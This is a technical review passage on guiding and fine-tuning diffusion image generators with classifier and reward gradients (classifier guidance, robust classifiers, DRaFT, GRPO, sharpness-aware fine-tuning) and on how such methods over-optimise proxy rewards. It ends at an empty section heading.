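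Suppose the user wants class $y$. By Bayes' rule, the sampler should multiply the density of each possible next image $x$ by $p(y\mid x)$, the probability that the classifier assigns to $y$. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, replace $\log p(y\mid x)$ with a straight line of slope $g = \nabla_x \log p(y\mid x)$, measured at μ. The log-density of the next image becomes

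$$-\tfrac12 (x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu) + (x-\mu)^\top g + \text{constant}.$$

Completing the square gives a normal distribution with the same covariance and mean $\mu+\Sigma g$. The sampler therefore only has to shift the mean, and a factor $s$ controls the strength of the shift:

$$\mu' = \mu + s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_x \log p(y\mid x).$$

The linear approximation is accurate only if the classifier's gradient hardly changes across the width of one step. So the derivation assumes that the log-probability is β-smooth, with β small compared with $\Sigma^{-1}$.

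Dhariwal and Nichol found $s=1$ too weak for a generator trained without class labels. The classifier gave the finished images a probability of about 50% for the intended class, but they did not look like that class. At $s=10$, the probability approached 100% and the images looked right. Precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, rose from 0.56 to 0.76. Recall, the share of real images that the generator's range covers, fell from 0.65 to 0.44. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) still describes this loss of variety as a drawback of classifier guidance.

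### Classifying an image that is mostly noise

Most classifiers are trained on clean photographs, but guidance begins with an image that is almost all noise. In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested a classifier trained on clean images to label small celebrity portraits as female or not. Its accuracy fell to chance less than a quarter of the way through a 400-step noising process. They also divided the change in its gradient between neighbouring noise levels by the distance between the two images, which is effectively an estimate of β along the route. The gradient changed far more abruptly than it did for a classifier trained on noised images. When they used the clean-trained classifier for guidance without any correction, it moved the images so far off the sampling path that the sampler produced nothing usable.

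Dhariwal and Nichol had avoided this by training their classifier on images with the same noise that the diffusion model uses. But this ties the classifier to one diffusion model, and the classifier must be retrained if the noise schedule changes.

The other repair keeps the clean-trained classifier and changes its input. Rearranging the mixing formula gives a one-step prediction of the clean image,

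$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}},$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's noise prediction. The classifier scores $\hat x_0$, and the gradient passes back through the diffusion network to $x_t$. This restored most of the accuracy in the experiment by Vaeth and colleagues and made the gradient much steadier, though still less steady than with noise training. It also takes far more memory.

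The prediction $\hat x_0$ is an average over all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. If a face might be turned left or right, $\hat x_0$ is a blend of the two. Correct guidance would use the average of the classifier's probabilities for the possible images, which can be quite different from its probability for their blend. *ExpertGen* (2025) makes a related claim, that these predictions are too far from real images to give reliable guidance at most steps.

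Vaeth and colleagues steadied the gradient further with a moving average, which gives each new gradient a weight of 0.01 and the running average a weight of 0.99. This combination produced images closer to real portraits of the target class than the noise-trained classifier did, but they used no moving average with that classifier. On larger portraits, the guiding classifier itself labelled more than 99% of the results as female, so that figure measures the proxy reward.

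### Guidance from an adversarially trained classifier

Training a classifier on noisy images makes it accurate on them, but its gradient may still be poor. In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) tested whether adversarial training would improve the gradient. They trained Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier architecture from scratch on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They added a random amount of noise to each photograph, then altered the noisy image to make the classifier mislabel it, using up to seven gradient steps that increased the classifier's loss. They then trained the classifier to label the altered image correctly.

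The alteration was limited to a Euclidean length of 0.5. Spread evenly over the 49,152 colour values in a 128 × 128 image, that is about 0.002 each, which is tiny on either usual scale (0 to 1, or −1 to 1). The attack stopped as soon as the classifier made a mistake. An untrained classifier is nearly always wrong, so training began with mostly unaltered images and became harder as the classifier improved.

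Kawar and colleagues justify the method with a proof that ordinary training leaves gradients undetermined, but the proof doesn't cover the gradient that guidance uses. It relies on adding the same function $h(x)$ to every raw class score, which changes the gradient of each score but not the probabilities or the loss. Guidance differentiates the log-probability, from which $h(x)$ cancels. The function also cancels from the loss that the attack follows, so adversarial training would not correct the change either. A better justification is that, as with the ripple proxy, accurate probabilities don't guarantee an accurate slope. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) proves that a small classification error ensures accurate guidance, but only for classifiers that also satisfy smoothness conditions. Adversarial training pushes a classifier towards smoothness because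 it discourages narrow, steep ripples, which let a small alteration change the answer.

Kawar and colleagues plotted the gradients of both classifiers for a handful of photographs. The ordinary noise-trained classifier's gradients looked largely like static, while the robust classifier's highlighted features of the object. When they changed a photograph to raise the probability of another class, the robust classifier also gave a more recognisable result.

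The gain in image quality was smaller. The usual measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images as seen by a standard image network; lower is better. With each classifier at its best strength, FID was 5.91 without guidance, 2.97 with the ordinary classifier and 2.85 with the robust one. Precision and recall at equal strengths make a fairer comparison:

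| Strength $s$ | Ordinary: precision | Ordinary: recall | Robust: precision | Robust: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.39 |

The robust classifier does slightly better in almost every comparison. On CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller, the best FID was 7.58 with the robust classifier, 7.62 with the ordinary one and 7.67 with no guidance.

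*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) points out that classifier guidance resembles an adversarial attack on an image classifier. FID is itself computed with a network trained to classify images, so it could improve without the images looking any better. Kawar and colleagues therefore showed people 200 pairs of images, made from the same noise and class label, and asked which was more realistic and closer to the description. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier, 32.4% favoured the ordinary one and the rest had no preference. The robust classifier won 61.5% of pairs and lost 31.5%. This is probably the best evidence for the method, and it shows a real but moderate improvement.

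### Why people can interpret the gradients

Robust classifiers had shown this property before anyone used them to guide diffusion models. If an optimiser changes an image's pixels to raise an ordinary classifier's score for some class, the result usually looks like a grainy copy of the original, whereas with an adversarially trained classifier it starts to look like the class. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect with randomised smoothing, which uses Gaussian noise instead of adversarial attacks to make a classifier robust. The ordinary classifier in the guidance experiment was also trained on noisy images, so it was probably somewhat robust already, which may be why replacing it helped so little.

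The relationship also holds in reverse. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers to have interpretable gradients and found that they resisted adversarial attacks better.

One explanation is that robust classifiers rely on different evidence from ordinary ones, which gain accuracy from any pattern that correlates with the label, however faint. An attacker can reverse a faint pattern with a small change to the image, so adversarial training favours the strong features that people also notice.

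*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) gives a more geometric explanation. Natural images occupy a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. If a classifier is more robust to changes that leave this surface than to changes along it, its gradient must lie nearly along the surface. The 60-number design example shows how training could cause this. Suppose a linear score $w\cdot x$ separates two classes. The worst change of length $\epsilon$ shifts the score by $\epsilon\|w\|$ towards the wrong class. The 59 slopes in directions where the data never vary add to $\|w\|$ but don't improve any prediction, so adversarial training, unlike ordinary training, shrinks them towards zero.

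If this account is right, following a robust gradient tends to turn one plausible image into another. That would prevent the static, but the new image could still be the wrong one, because a classifier can also make broad errors along the surface.

### What robustness costs

Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the classifier, so using seven steps multiplies the computation needed for training by up to eight. Kawar and colleagues trained for 240,000 batches of 128 images on two GPUs, which is modest compared with the computation needed to train a large image generator. Once trained, their classifier takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one of the same size. But training it requires a large labelled dataset, and existing robust classifiers can't replace it because they were not trained on images with the diffusion model's noise.

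Robustness can also reduce accuracy on ordinary images. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) found that the reduction depends on the size of the attacks used in training. Classifiers trained against small alterations did not resist attacks well, but they kept nearly normal accuracy and still had interpretable gradients, which may be enough for guidance.

Robust classifiers are also less confident. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports typical confidence of 60–70% on CIFAR-10 images they classify correctly, compared with 95% or more for many ordinary networks. Lower confidence could help guidance. With two classes, the gradient of $\log p$ is $1-p$ times the gradient of the difference between the raw scores, so it shrinks as $p$ approaches 1.

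There may also be a privacy risk, because model inversion attacks reconstruct private training images by following a classifier's gradients. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes evidence that these attacks work better when the gradients lie closer to the surface formed by realistic images.

### Averaging over random augmentations

Many developers prefer to use an existing network, such as a face recogniser or a model that matches images to text. Training-free guidance applies this network to the predicted clean image $\hat x_0$. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) show in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* that this can fail. With an ordinary classifier as the guide and "indigo bird" as the target, one run reached a low loss without producing a convincing bird. They attribute this to "adversarial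 gradients", which lower the loss without moving the image towards the intended content.

Shen and colleagues trace the problem to a lack of smoothness. If a loss never exceeds $C$ in absolute value, its average over Gaussian noise of width $\sigma$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $C\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$, even if the original loss has jumps. The averaged loss is also β-smooth, with β at most $2C/\sigma^2$. (The paper states $2C/\sigma$, but its integral gives $2C/\sigma^2$.) They use this result to explain why classifiers trained on noisy images give better gradients. The result applies only by analogy, because training on noisy images is not the same as averaging a finished network's outputs over noise.

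An image has so many pixels that Shen and colleagues expected a direct Gaussian average to need an impractical number of noisy copies. They averaged over random augmentations instead:

$$g_t = \frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{T\in\mathcal T}\nabla_{x_t}\,\ell\big(f(T(\hat x_0)),y\big),$$

where $f$ is the guiding network, ℓ is its loss and each $T$ moves, resizes, recolours or partly blanks out the image. These transformations vary in only a few ways, so a small sample covers them better. The average mostly removes errors that depend on the exact position of a few pixels, but not a preference for, say, leafy backgrounds.

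In a test without a diffusion model, 1,000 gradient steps on an ordinary classifier produced nothing recognisable. With ten augmentations per step, the object's colour and rough shape appeared. When a diffusion model was used, ten augmentations raised the time per diffusion step only from 0.541 to 0.571 seconds, because the diffusion network accounts for most of the computation.

The full method also adapted the step size, so its results don't isolate the effect of augmentation. Compared with FreeDoM, which it builds on, the method lowered FID from 52.2 to 41.3 for sketch-guided faces and from 46.1 to 41.3 for text-guided faces. With text guidance on ImageNet, it raised a text-match score from 25.9 to 27.7. That score was computed with a larger version of the guiding network, so it is a somewhat independent check. Shen and colleagues concede that adversarial gradients can't be fully eliminated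 without training.

Averaging over Gaussian noise may be more practical than expected. *Finetuning-Free Diffusion Model with Adaptive Constraint Guidance for Inorganic Crystal Structure Generation* (2026) describes a 2024 framework that does this, Training-Free Guidance, and notes that using fewer noisy copies hardly worsens the results, possibly because each step draws fresh noise and the errors average out over the run.

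### Reward guidance in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use the same method with learned models of human preference in place of classifiers. *RadAG* (2026) describes the main obstacle as computational, because an exact gradient requires backpropagation through the reward model, the image decoder and the whole generator at every step. Newer methods approximate part of this calculation or, like *RadAG*, apply the gradient to a late layer of the generator. Robust classifiers are still used, for example in *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), and *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) extends the idea of robustness to reward models used to change a generator's weights.

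It is hard to tell which training-free method works best. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (2026) surveyed 17 papers on guidance methods and found that only two used the recommended 50,000 images to compute FID. Most used between 1,000 and 2,048, too few for reliable comparisons. The same caution applies to the FID gains that Shen and colleagues report for faces, which come from 1,000 samples per condition. None of the 17 papers used a measure designed to distinguish successful guidance from a loss of image quality.

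Smoother gradients would not fix every failure. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) guided FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters, using very simple rewards. Rewarding brightness in one region removed the welder the prompt asked for, and rewarding blueness produced a flat blue picture without the requested artist and candles. These rewards are about as smooth as a reward can be, so jagged gradients can't explain the failures. The rewards left out most of what the user wanted. A damped form of guidance kept the welder, the artist and the candlelight while reaching a high reward. It prevented reward hacking at least as well as a method that used eight samples per step, with an eighth of the computation.

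## Fine-tuning image generators by backpropagating a reward

Guidance requires new reward gradients for every image. A developer can instead use reward gradients only during training, so that the generator produces higher-scoring images without extra computation afterwards. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) presents a version of this called DRaFT (direct reward fine-tuning), which computes a pathwise gradient by backpropagating through the sampling procedure. The reward model scores only finished images, which avoids the problem of scoring images that are still mostly noise.

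### From a prompt to a weight update

Clark and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model that denoises a compressed version of the image, called a latent. A separate decoder network turns the finished latent into pixels.

Each update starts with a prompt and random noise. The sampler runs 50 denoising steps without adding more randomness, the decoder produces the image, and the reward model scores it. The software differentiates the score with respect to the pixels, then works backwards through the decoder and the denoising steps to the generator's weights. The optimiser changes the weights in the direction that raises the score.

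Storing every intermediate result of 50 steps would take too much memory, so DRaFT uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and gradient checkpointing. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains only a small correction, so a layer computes $W_0x + BAx$, where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices with few entries. Gradient checkpointing keeps only the latent that enters each step and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. The smaller training runs took about an hour and a half on four Google TPUv4 chips.

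The reward must be differentiable, but developers can sometimes rewrite one that isn't. Common JPEG software has no usable derivative, for example, so Clark and colleagues wrote a differentiable version and trained the generator to make images that compress well.

### Why differentiating through all 50 steps trained badly

Let $x_t$ be the latent with $t$ steps still to go, and let $J_t$ be the derivative of $x_{t-1}$ with respect to $x_t$. The weights θ act at every step, so the chain rule gives one term per step:

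$$\nabla_\theta r = \sum_{t=1}^{50} \big(J_1 J_2 \cdots J_{t-1}\,\partial_\theta x_{t-1}\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_{x_0} r,$$

where $\partial_\theta x_{t-1}$ is the direct effect of the weights on one step with its input held fixed, and $r$ includes the decoder. The term for the final denoising step contains no $J$ at all, but the term for the first step contains 49 of them. If each one stretched the relevant direction by a factor of 1.2, their product would be about 7,600. If each one shrank it by a factor of 0.8, the product would be about 0.00002. This can happen even if the reward is perfectly smooth, because the product depends only on the sampler.

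Clark and colleagues measured the gradient's length and concluded that it explodes as they differentiate through more steps. Occasional batches with far longer gradients than the rest are a more likely cause of trouble than consistently long gradients, which would do little harm because their optimiser, a variant of Adam, rescales them. The tests of gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length, fit this explanation. Training went much better with a limit of 0.001 than with a limit of 1,000 when they differentiated through all 50 steps, but the limit made almost no difference when they differentiated through only the last step.

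Clipping only partly solved the problem. DRaFT-K, which backpropagates through only the last $K$ steps, worked much better. The table gives scores on HPSv2, a model of human preferences that was also the training reward. Every fine-tuned model trained for 10,000 updates.

| Method | Denoising steps differentiated | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 0.2695 |
| DRaFT | all 50 | 0.3033 |
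| DRaFT-30 | last 30 | 0.3116 |
| DRaFT-10 | last 10 | 0.3431 |
| DRaFT-5 | last 5 | 0.3500 |
| DRaFT-1 | last 1 | 0.3467 |

Five steps scored slightly higher than one, but Clark and colleagues found that one step gave the best reward for the computation used.

It is surprising that discarding 49 of the full gradient's 50 terms helps, since the full gradient is the correct one. The last-step gradient was also nearly at right angles to any gradient that covered more than 30 steps. This may only mean that the discarded terms are very long. If they added up to a vector 20 times as long as the last-step term, pointing in an unrelated direction, the angle would be about 87 degrees even if the last-step term were an excellent direction for the update. If so, truncation introduces some bias but removes a lot of noise.

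Training on only the last sampling step can change more than fine detail, because the model uses the same weights at every step. Clark and colleagues tested this by starting sampling with the original weights and switching to the fine-tuned ones near the end. The images changed substantially only if the fine-tuned weights ran for at least 10 to 20 steps. Switching the fine-tuned weights off partway through showed that they matter early in sampling too.

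### DRaFT-LV, ReFL and AlignProp

With $K=1$, most of the computation goes into making the image, so DRaFT-LV (for "low variance") computes extra gradients from each one. It adds a little fresh noise to the finished image, removes it with a single denoising step, scores the result and differentiates through that step. Doing this twice per image and adding the new gradients to the original one made training about twice as efficient, while adding about 10% more computation.

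A variant that needed less compute calculated the reward's input gradient once, on the original image, and reused it for the copies. Training was unstable and the model did not learn effectively. Clark and colleagues suggest that the input gradient may differ too much between an image and its copies, even though they differ only by the effect of a little noise. If so, the reward's slope changes abruptly over very small distances, and DRaFT-LV may help partly by averaging over these changes, much as Gaussian smoothing does.

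ReFL is an earlier method, introduced with the ImageReward preference model. It stops sampling at a random step near the end, predicts the clean image in a single step and differentiates only through that prediction. If it always stopped at the last step, it would be identical to DRaFT-1. When it stops earlier, the reward model scores a blurred prediction, which is also a problem in guidance. In the HPSv2 comparison, where ReFL could stop at any of the last 20 steps, it scored 0.3427, just below DRaFT-1. DRaFT-LV scored highest, at 0.3536.

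AlignProp, which Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues introduced at about the same time as DRaFT, also backpropagates through sampling into low-rank weights. It differentiates through a random number of steps in each update, so it amounts to DRaFT-K with a varying $K$.

### How much faster it is, and at what

Clark and colleagues compared DRaFT with DDPO, a policy-gradient method that treats each denoising step as a random choice and makes the choices that led to high-scoring images more likely. They used the names of 45 common animals as prompts and the LAION aesthetic predictor as the reward. The predictor is a small network that rates images from 1 to 10 using features from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

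DDPO reached an aesthetic score of 7.4 after scoring 50,000 images. Clark and colleagues claim that DRaFT raises this score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. If this ratio counts scored images, DRaFT needed fewer than 250 images, or about 60 updates of four images each. A speedup this large is plausible because DRaFT uses an input gradient, which gives a slope for every pixel, while DDPO uses only a single number per image. But the ratio measures only how fast the proxy reward rises.

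"Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards" also tested the deterministic policy gradient, the actor-critic method used for robots, with an adapted copy of the reward model as the critic. It beat the version of DRaFT that backpropagates through all 50 sampling steps, but not the truncated versions. One difficulty was that the critic predicted the final reward poorly from very noisy images.

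The larger experiments used HPSv2 and PickScore, two versions of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between pairs of images. A generator trained on a weighted sum of these and the aesthetic score made more detailed and stylised pictures. Given the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", it almost always drew that scene, while the original model did so less than half the time. But it sometimes added the same detail when given a prompt for a simple drawing.

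The gains transferred only partly from one reward model to another. Training DRaFT-1 on PickScore raised the HPSv2 score from 0.2695 to 0.2875, less than a quarter of the gain from training on HPSv2 directly. This may be partly because the two reward models reflect different tastes. However, DRaFT-LV outscored DRaFT-1 on HPSv2 when both were trained on HPSv2, but not when both were trained on PickScore. Changing the prompts mattered less, as DRaFT-1 still reached 0.3332 after training on HPSv2 with a different prompt collection.

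### Collapse and the attempts to prevent it

On the aesthetic score, the images improved at first, but the generator eventually produced nearly the same high-scoring image every time. Clark and colleagues call this reward hacking. They tried to restore variety by applying dropout to the aesthetic predictor, switching off a random part of the network each time it scored an image. The generator still produced nearly identical images with 95% of the units switched off. Random dropout should average out errors that depend on a few units, so the failure suggests that the predictor generally scores this kind of image highly.

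They also added a reward for differences between images in the same batch. Measuring these differences pixel by pixel didn't give satisfactory variety. With a perceptual measure and a large weight, the images became more varied, but their aesthetic scores fell and they could look overly stylised.

For the milder problem of overfitting to the reward, they trained on HPSv2 and used PickScore as a rough independent check. They compared three remedies:

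- scaling the learned correction after training, so that each layer computes $W_0x + \alpha BAx$ with α below 1;
- stopping the training early;
- adding a KL penalty, which here is the squared difference between the noise predictions of the original and fine-tuned models.

Scaling the weights gave the best trade-off between the two scores. It also lets a developer try many values of α on one finished model, whereas each strength of KL penalty needs its own training run. The model trained on all three rewards used α = 0.75.

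The result is weaker evidence against KL penalties in general. Clark and colleagues computed the penalty only at the last denoising step, although their own tests show that the new weights also matter at much earlier steps. PickScore is also an imperfect measure, because it and HPSv2 are fine-tuned from the same CLIP model and may share its errors.

In another experiment, Clark and colleagues fine-tuned a generator to make pictures of bears, dogs and mice that an ordinary ImageNet classifier would label as cats. The fine-tuned generator kept the animals' shapes but gave them cat-like textures, so the images fooled the classifier while staying recognisable. Reward hacking by direct gradient ascent on pixels adds static instead, because no generator limits the possible images.

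### Does differentiating the reward cause more hacking?

Backpropagating a reward plausibly makes reward hacking more likely than policy-gradient training does. The input gradient points to tiny changes that raise the score, including ones that a generator would almost never make by chance. A policy gradient can use such a change only if it appears in the sampled images. Methods such as RSA-FT are based on this reasoning and are designed to flatten the reward before differentiating it.

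With the same sampler and reward, exact pathwise and policy gradients are equal, because both are the gradient of the expected reward. Any difference in reward hacking must therefore come from how methods estimate that gradient, how far they train and what penalties they use.

Two papers by Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use the term reward backpropagation to mean giving the final image's score to every denoising step during policy-gradient training. Neither is about differentiating the reward model. *Explore or Converge?* says that reward hacking is rooted in "indiscriminate reward backpropagation", and *Do Less, Achieve More* says that backpropagating the reward makes hacking worse.

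Giving every step the same score isn't an error in itself either. The log-probability of a whole denoising path is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps, so the policy gradient multiplies each step's term by the final reward. This can make the gradient estimate noisy, but it doesn't change the objective, so it can't explain why the images that maximise the proxy are bad.

The experiments in these papers are still useful because they compare policy-gradient methods with other reinforcement-learning methods at roughly equal reward. *Explore or Converge?* trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with each method until its aesthetic score was near 6. At that point, FID was 95.2 for DDPO and 53.3 for a later method, B2Diff, although B2Diff had a slightly higher aesthetic score. The paper's own method, which uses the preference reward only in the middle of denoising, reached 49.4. In *Do Less, Achieve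 More*, two methods that had both reached an aesthetic score of 7 had average ImageReward scores of 0.97 and −0.47. Methods that never differentiate the reward can therefore differ greatly in how much they degrade the images, even when they reach similar reward scores.

In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) found severe reward hacking under policy-gradient training. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO, which generates a group of images for each prompt (here 24) and rewards each image by how far its score is above or below the group's average. One proxy reward measured whether the image contained the requested text. The other, GenEval, checked properties such as the number, colour and position of objects. The table also gives scores from HPSv3, a newer model of human preferences that was not used in training.

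| Proxy reward | Training | Proxy score | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text accuracy | none | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Text accuracy | GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.2 |
| Text accuracy | GRPO, KL penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| Text accuracy | GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 |
| GenEval | none | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GenEval | GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GenEval | GRPO, KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
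| GenEval | GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

Without a penalty, the generator wrote the requested words accurately but produced noisy images with blurred backgrounds. These proxies leave out most of what makes an image good, so an optimiser can exploit them without a gradient.

GARDO applies the KL penalty only to images whose reward looks unreliable. For each image, it calculates the share of the batch that the image beats on the proxy reward, then subtracts the average share that it beats on two other reward models. It penalises only the roughly 10% of images with the largest gaps. It also updates the reference model periodically, so that the penalty doesn't hold back a generator that has improved, and gives extra credit to good images that differ from the rest of their group.

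This kept nearly all the proxy reward and most of the quality. On GenEval, however, the HPSv3 score still ended below the original model's. An ordinary KL penalty kept it higher but gave a lower proxy score. HPSv3 is a fairer check than ImageReward or the aesthetic score, because GARDO uses those two to decide which images to penalise.

He and colleagues also point out that GRPO can exaggerate small errors even though it doesn't differentiate the reward. It divides each image's advantage over the group average by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two, scores of 0.80 and 0.81 therefore produce the same normalised advantages as scores of 0.2 and 0.9, even if the difference of 0.01 is only noise. Removing the division helped only slightly, raising the HPSv3 score from 8.11 to 8.32 in the text task.

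### One target for both kinds of training

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, show that many of these methods approximate the same target. If α is the strength of the KL penalty, the best distribution of noisy images at time $t$ satisfies

$$\nabla \log p^*_t(x_t) = \nabla \log p^{\text{ref}}_t(x_t) + \frac{1}{\alpha}\nabla V_t(x_t).$$

Here $p^{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's distribution, and the value $V_t$ measures the reward a noisy image is likely to lead to. A diffusion model already learns the gradient of the log-density, so fine-tuning amounts to adding the gradient of $V_t$. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate the gradient of $V_t$ and how much weight they give each step.

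ReFL estimates the reward gradient by differentiating the reward of a predicted clean image. This estimate has low variance but is badly biased early in sampling, when the latent is mostly noise. DRaFT-K differentiates the reward of the finished image, but backpropagates through only the last $K$ sampling steps. Policy-gradient methods multiply the final reward by the random noise added at a step, which gives an estimate that is correct on average but can take many samples to become accurate. These estimates are noisiest near the end of sampling, where backpropagating the reward works best.

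In a two-dimensional example where they could calculate the correct answer, Lee and colleagues found that a biased estimate could be more accurate than an unbiased one for the same amount of computation. This agrees with the success of truncation in DRaFT.

Lee and colleagues also improved some existing gradient methods by taking the reward gradient at the finished image and applying it directly to earlier steps. This skips the long product of derivatives, so the gradient can't explode, but it is no longer exact. They also gave more weight to the early steps, where the layout of the image takes shape. On a newer version of HPSv2, the reward rose faster, with a competitive trade-off between reward and distance from the original model. Their redesigned policy-gradient method reached 0.97 on GenEval with an estimated fifth of the training compute reported for an earlier method, TempFlow-GRPO.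 They did not rerun TempFlow-GRPO, so there is no comparison of how far the two models moved from the original to reach their scores. They say their changes do not eliminate reward hacking.

Both kinds of training have the same target, which suggests that much of the hacking comes from the reward and the strength of the penalty, however the gradient is estimated. If a proxy reward scores bad images above good ones, both should move towards the bad images. But methods that backpropagate the reward have mostly emphasised the late denoising steps, which could make them more likely to exploit texture and fine detail, while policy-gradient methods may more often exploit layout and content.

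The evidence so far shows that policy-gradient training can lead to severe reward hacking, but not whether differentiating the reward makes hacking worse. None of these five papers compares the two kinds of training at equal reward or equal distance from the original model. Clark and colleagues compare DRaFT with DDPO by how quickly the reward rises. Lee and colleagues plot reward against KL divergence, but only for methods of the same kind, and the other three papers include no method that differentiates the reward. Comparing methods after equal numbers of updates would be misleading, because DRaFT raises the reward so much faster that it would reach the images the reward model overrates first, even if it did no more damage at any given score. A fair test would give both methods the same generator, sampler, reward and KL penalty, and ask people to judge the images from each at the same score.

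## Flattening the reward surface during image fine-tuning

If backpropagation leads a generator to exploit steep errors in its reward model, making the reward less steep should help. Kwanyoung Kim and Byeongsu Sim tried this in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, with a method called RSA-FT. They hypothesise that a reward model predicts human preference more accurately where its score is locally flat than where it is steep. Robust classifiers had already given better gradients for guidance, but Kim and Sim considered training an equally robust reward model impractical because it would need a more expressive network and more labelled data. They left the reward model unchanged and altered the point at which they took its gradient.

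### A penalty on steepness

RSA-FT replaces the score of an image with the lowest score within a small distance ρ of it:

$$\tilde r(x) = \min_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} r(x+\delta).$$

The sharpness measure $S_1$ is the average of $r(x)-\tilde r(x)$ over a set of images, so it measures how far the score can fall when an image changes slightly.

Finding the exact minimum would take a search, so Kim and Sim approximate it with one step. Over a short distance, $r(x+\delta) \approx r(x) + \delta\cdot\nabla r(x)$. The shift of length ρ that lowers this most points directly against the gradient:

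$$\delta = -\rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\|\nabla r(x)\|}, \qquad \tilde r(x) \approx r(x) - \rho\,\|\nabla r(x)\|.$$

To first order, the flattened reward is the ordinary reward minus a penalty proportional to the length of its input gradient, and $S_1$ is ρ times the average of that length.

The generator learns from the reward's gradient at the shifted image $x+\delta$. This gradient is approximately $\nabla r - \rho Hu$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $r$ and $u$ is the unit vector along $\nabla r$. The same expression is the gradient of $r - \rho\|\nabla r\|$, so one extra gradient evaluation replaces a second-derivative calculation.

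Flattening has no effect where the score rises in a straight line, because $H$ in the formula is then zero and the gradient stays the same, however steep or misleading it is. For example, He and colleagues list extreme colour saturation and visual noise among the flaws that generators exploit. Flattening could plausibly discourage the noise, but if the score rises steadily with saturation, the penalty is the same at every saturation level and the generator still learns to make oversaturated images.

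The penalty also vanishes at the top of any smooth peak, where the slope is zero. The bump proxy has a false peak at about 2.72. Replacing each reward with the exact minimum within a radius of 0.005 lowers this peak by about 0.00025 and hardly moves it. A radius of 3 would move the highest point to about 1.0, where true quality is −1.

Kim and Sim tried values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 for ρ and chose 0.01. Taken literally, a distance of 0.01 spread evenly over the 786,432 colour values in a 512 × 512 image changes each value by about 0.00001, less than 1% of the gap between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file. A shift this small can matter only if the reward's slope changes extremely abruptly. That is possible, since reusing one image's input gradient for slightly altered copies made DRaFT-LV unstable. If the slope doesn't change that abruptly, any benefit from the image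 perturbation must have another cause.

### Perturbing the generator's weights

RSA-FT applies the same idea to the generator's weights θ. It shifts them a distance $\rho_w$ in the direction that lowers the reward fastest, generates the image again, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. The first-order penalty is now $\rho_w\|\nabla_\theta r\|$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta r = J_\theta^\top\,\nabla_x r,$$

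where $J_\theta$ is the derivative of the image with respect to the weights. This penalty ignores steepness in directions that the generator can't produce by small changes to its weights. The image penalty covers all directions, including kinds of static that the generator would never make. Perturbing the weights is therefore the more targeted defence, at least in principle.

The procedure comes from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret et al., 2020) introduced for ordinary training. SAM searches for weights whose whole neighbourhood has low loss. It improved accuracy on several image-classification datasets and made the classifiers about as robust to wrong training labels as methods designed for that purpose. RSA-FT uses high reward in place of low loss.

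Foret and colleagues wanted flatness to help a classifier work on new examples from the same task, whereas Kim and Sim want it to correct for errors in a separate network, the reward model, whose weights never change. A generator can be insensitive to small changes in its own weights and still make images that the reward model badly overrates.

SAM may also improve a generator for reasons unrelated to the reward. *Understanding Flatness in Generative Models* reports that SAM makes diffusion models more robust, including to the small denoising errors that accumulate during sampling. Better images after weight perturbation might therefore come from a more stable sampler.

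### The worst case and the average

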